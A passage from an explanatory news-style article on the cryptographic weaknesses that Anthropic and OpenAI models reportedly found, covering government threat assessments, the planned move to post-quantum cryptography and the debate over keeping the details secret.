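They said there was no immediate threat to the public. PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reported that the government had already announced on 2 December that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the NSA and two other federal bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information in a separate notice. Both assessments could be true if attacks are possible but still difficult, though outsiders can't check this without the details.

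Mozilla can fix a mistake in Firefox on its own, but when many products share a weakness in their mathematics, the owner of each product has to replace the cryptographic method. The companies recommend moving to post-quantum cryptography, which rests on different mathematics and does not share these weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned, and other organisations may take longer. If the weaknesses affect the methods used to encrypt messages, changing methods does not protect messages that someone has already recorded.

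The decision to withhold the details resembles the one governments face with zero-days. Publication would help outsiders judge the danger and might persuade more organisations to change quickly, but it would also help attackers. The NSA's involvement complicates the decision because the agency both protects American communications and spies on foreign ones. There is no public evidence that it has used the weaknesses.

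Secrecy also works only until someone else makes the same discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI found such weaknesses within months of each other, which suggests that others could too, although the companies have not said whether they found the same ones. Their statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Someone who stole one of the unreleased models might not need the restricted files, because the model might be able to find the weaknesses again. The companies say they have tightened security around their most capable models and the findings.
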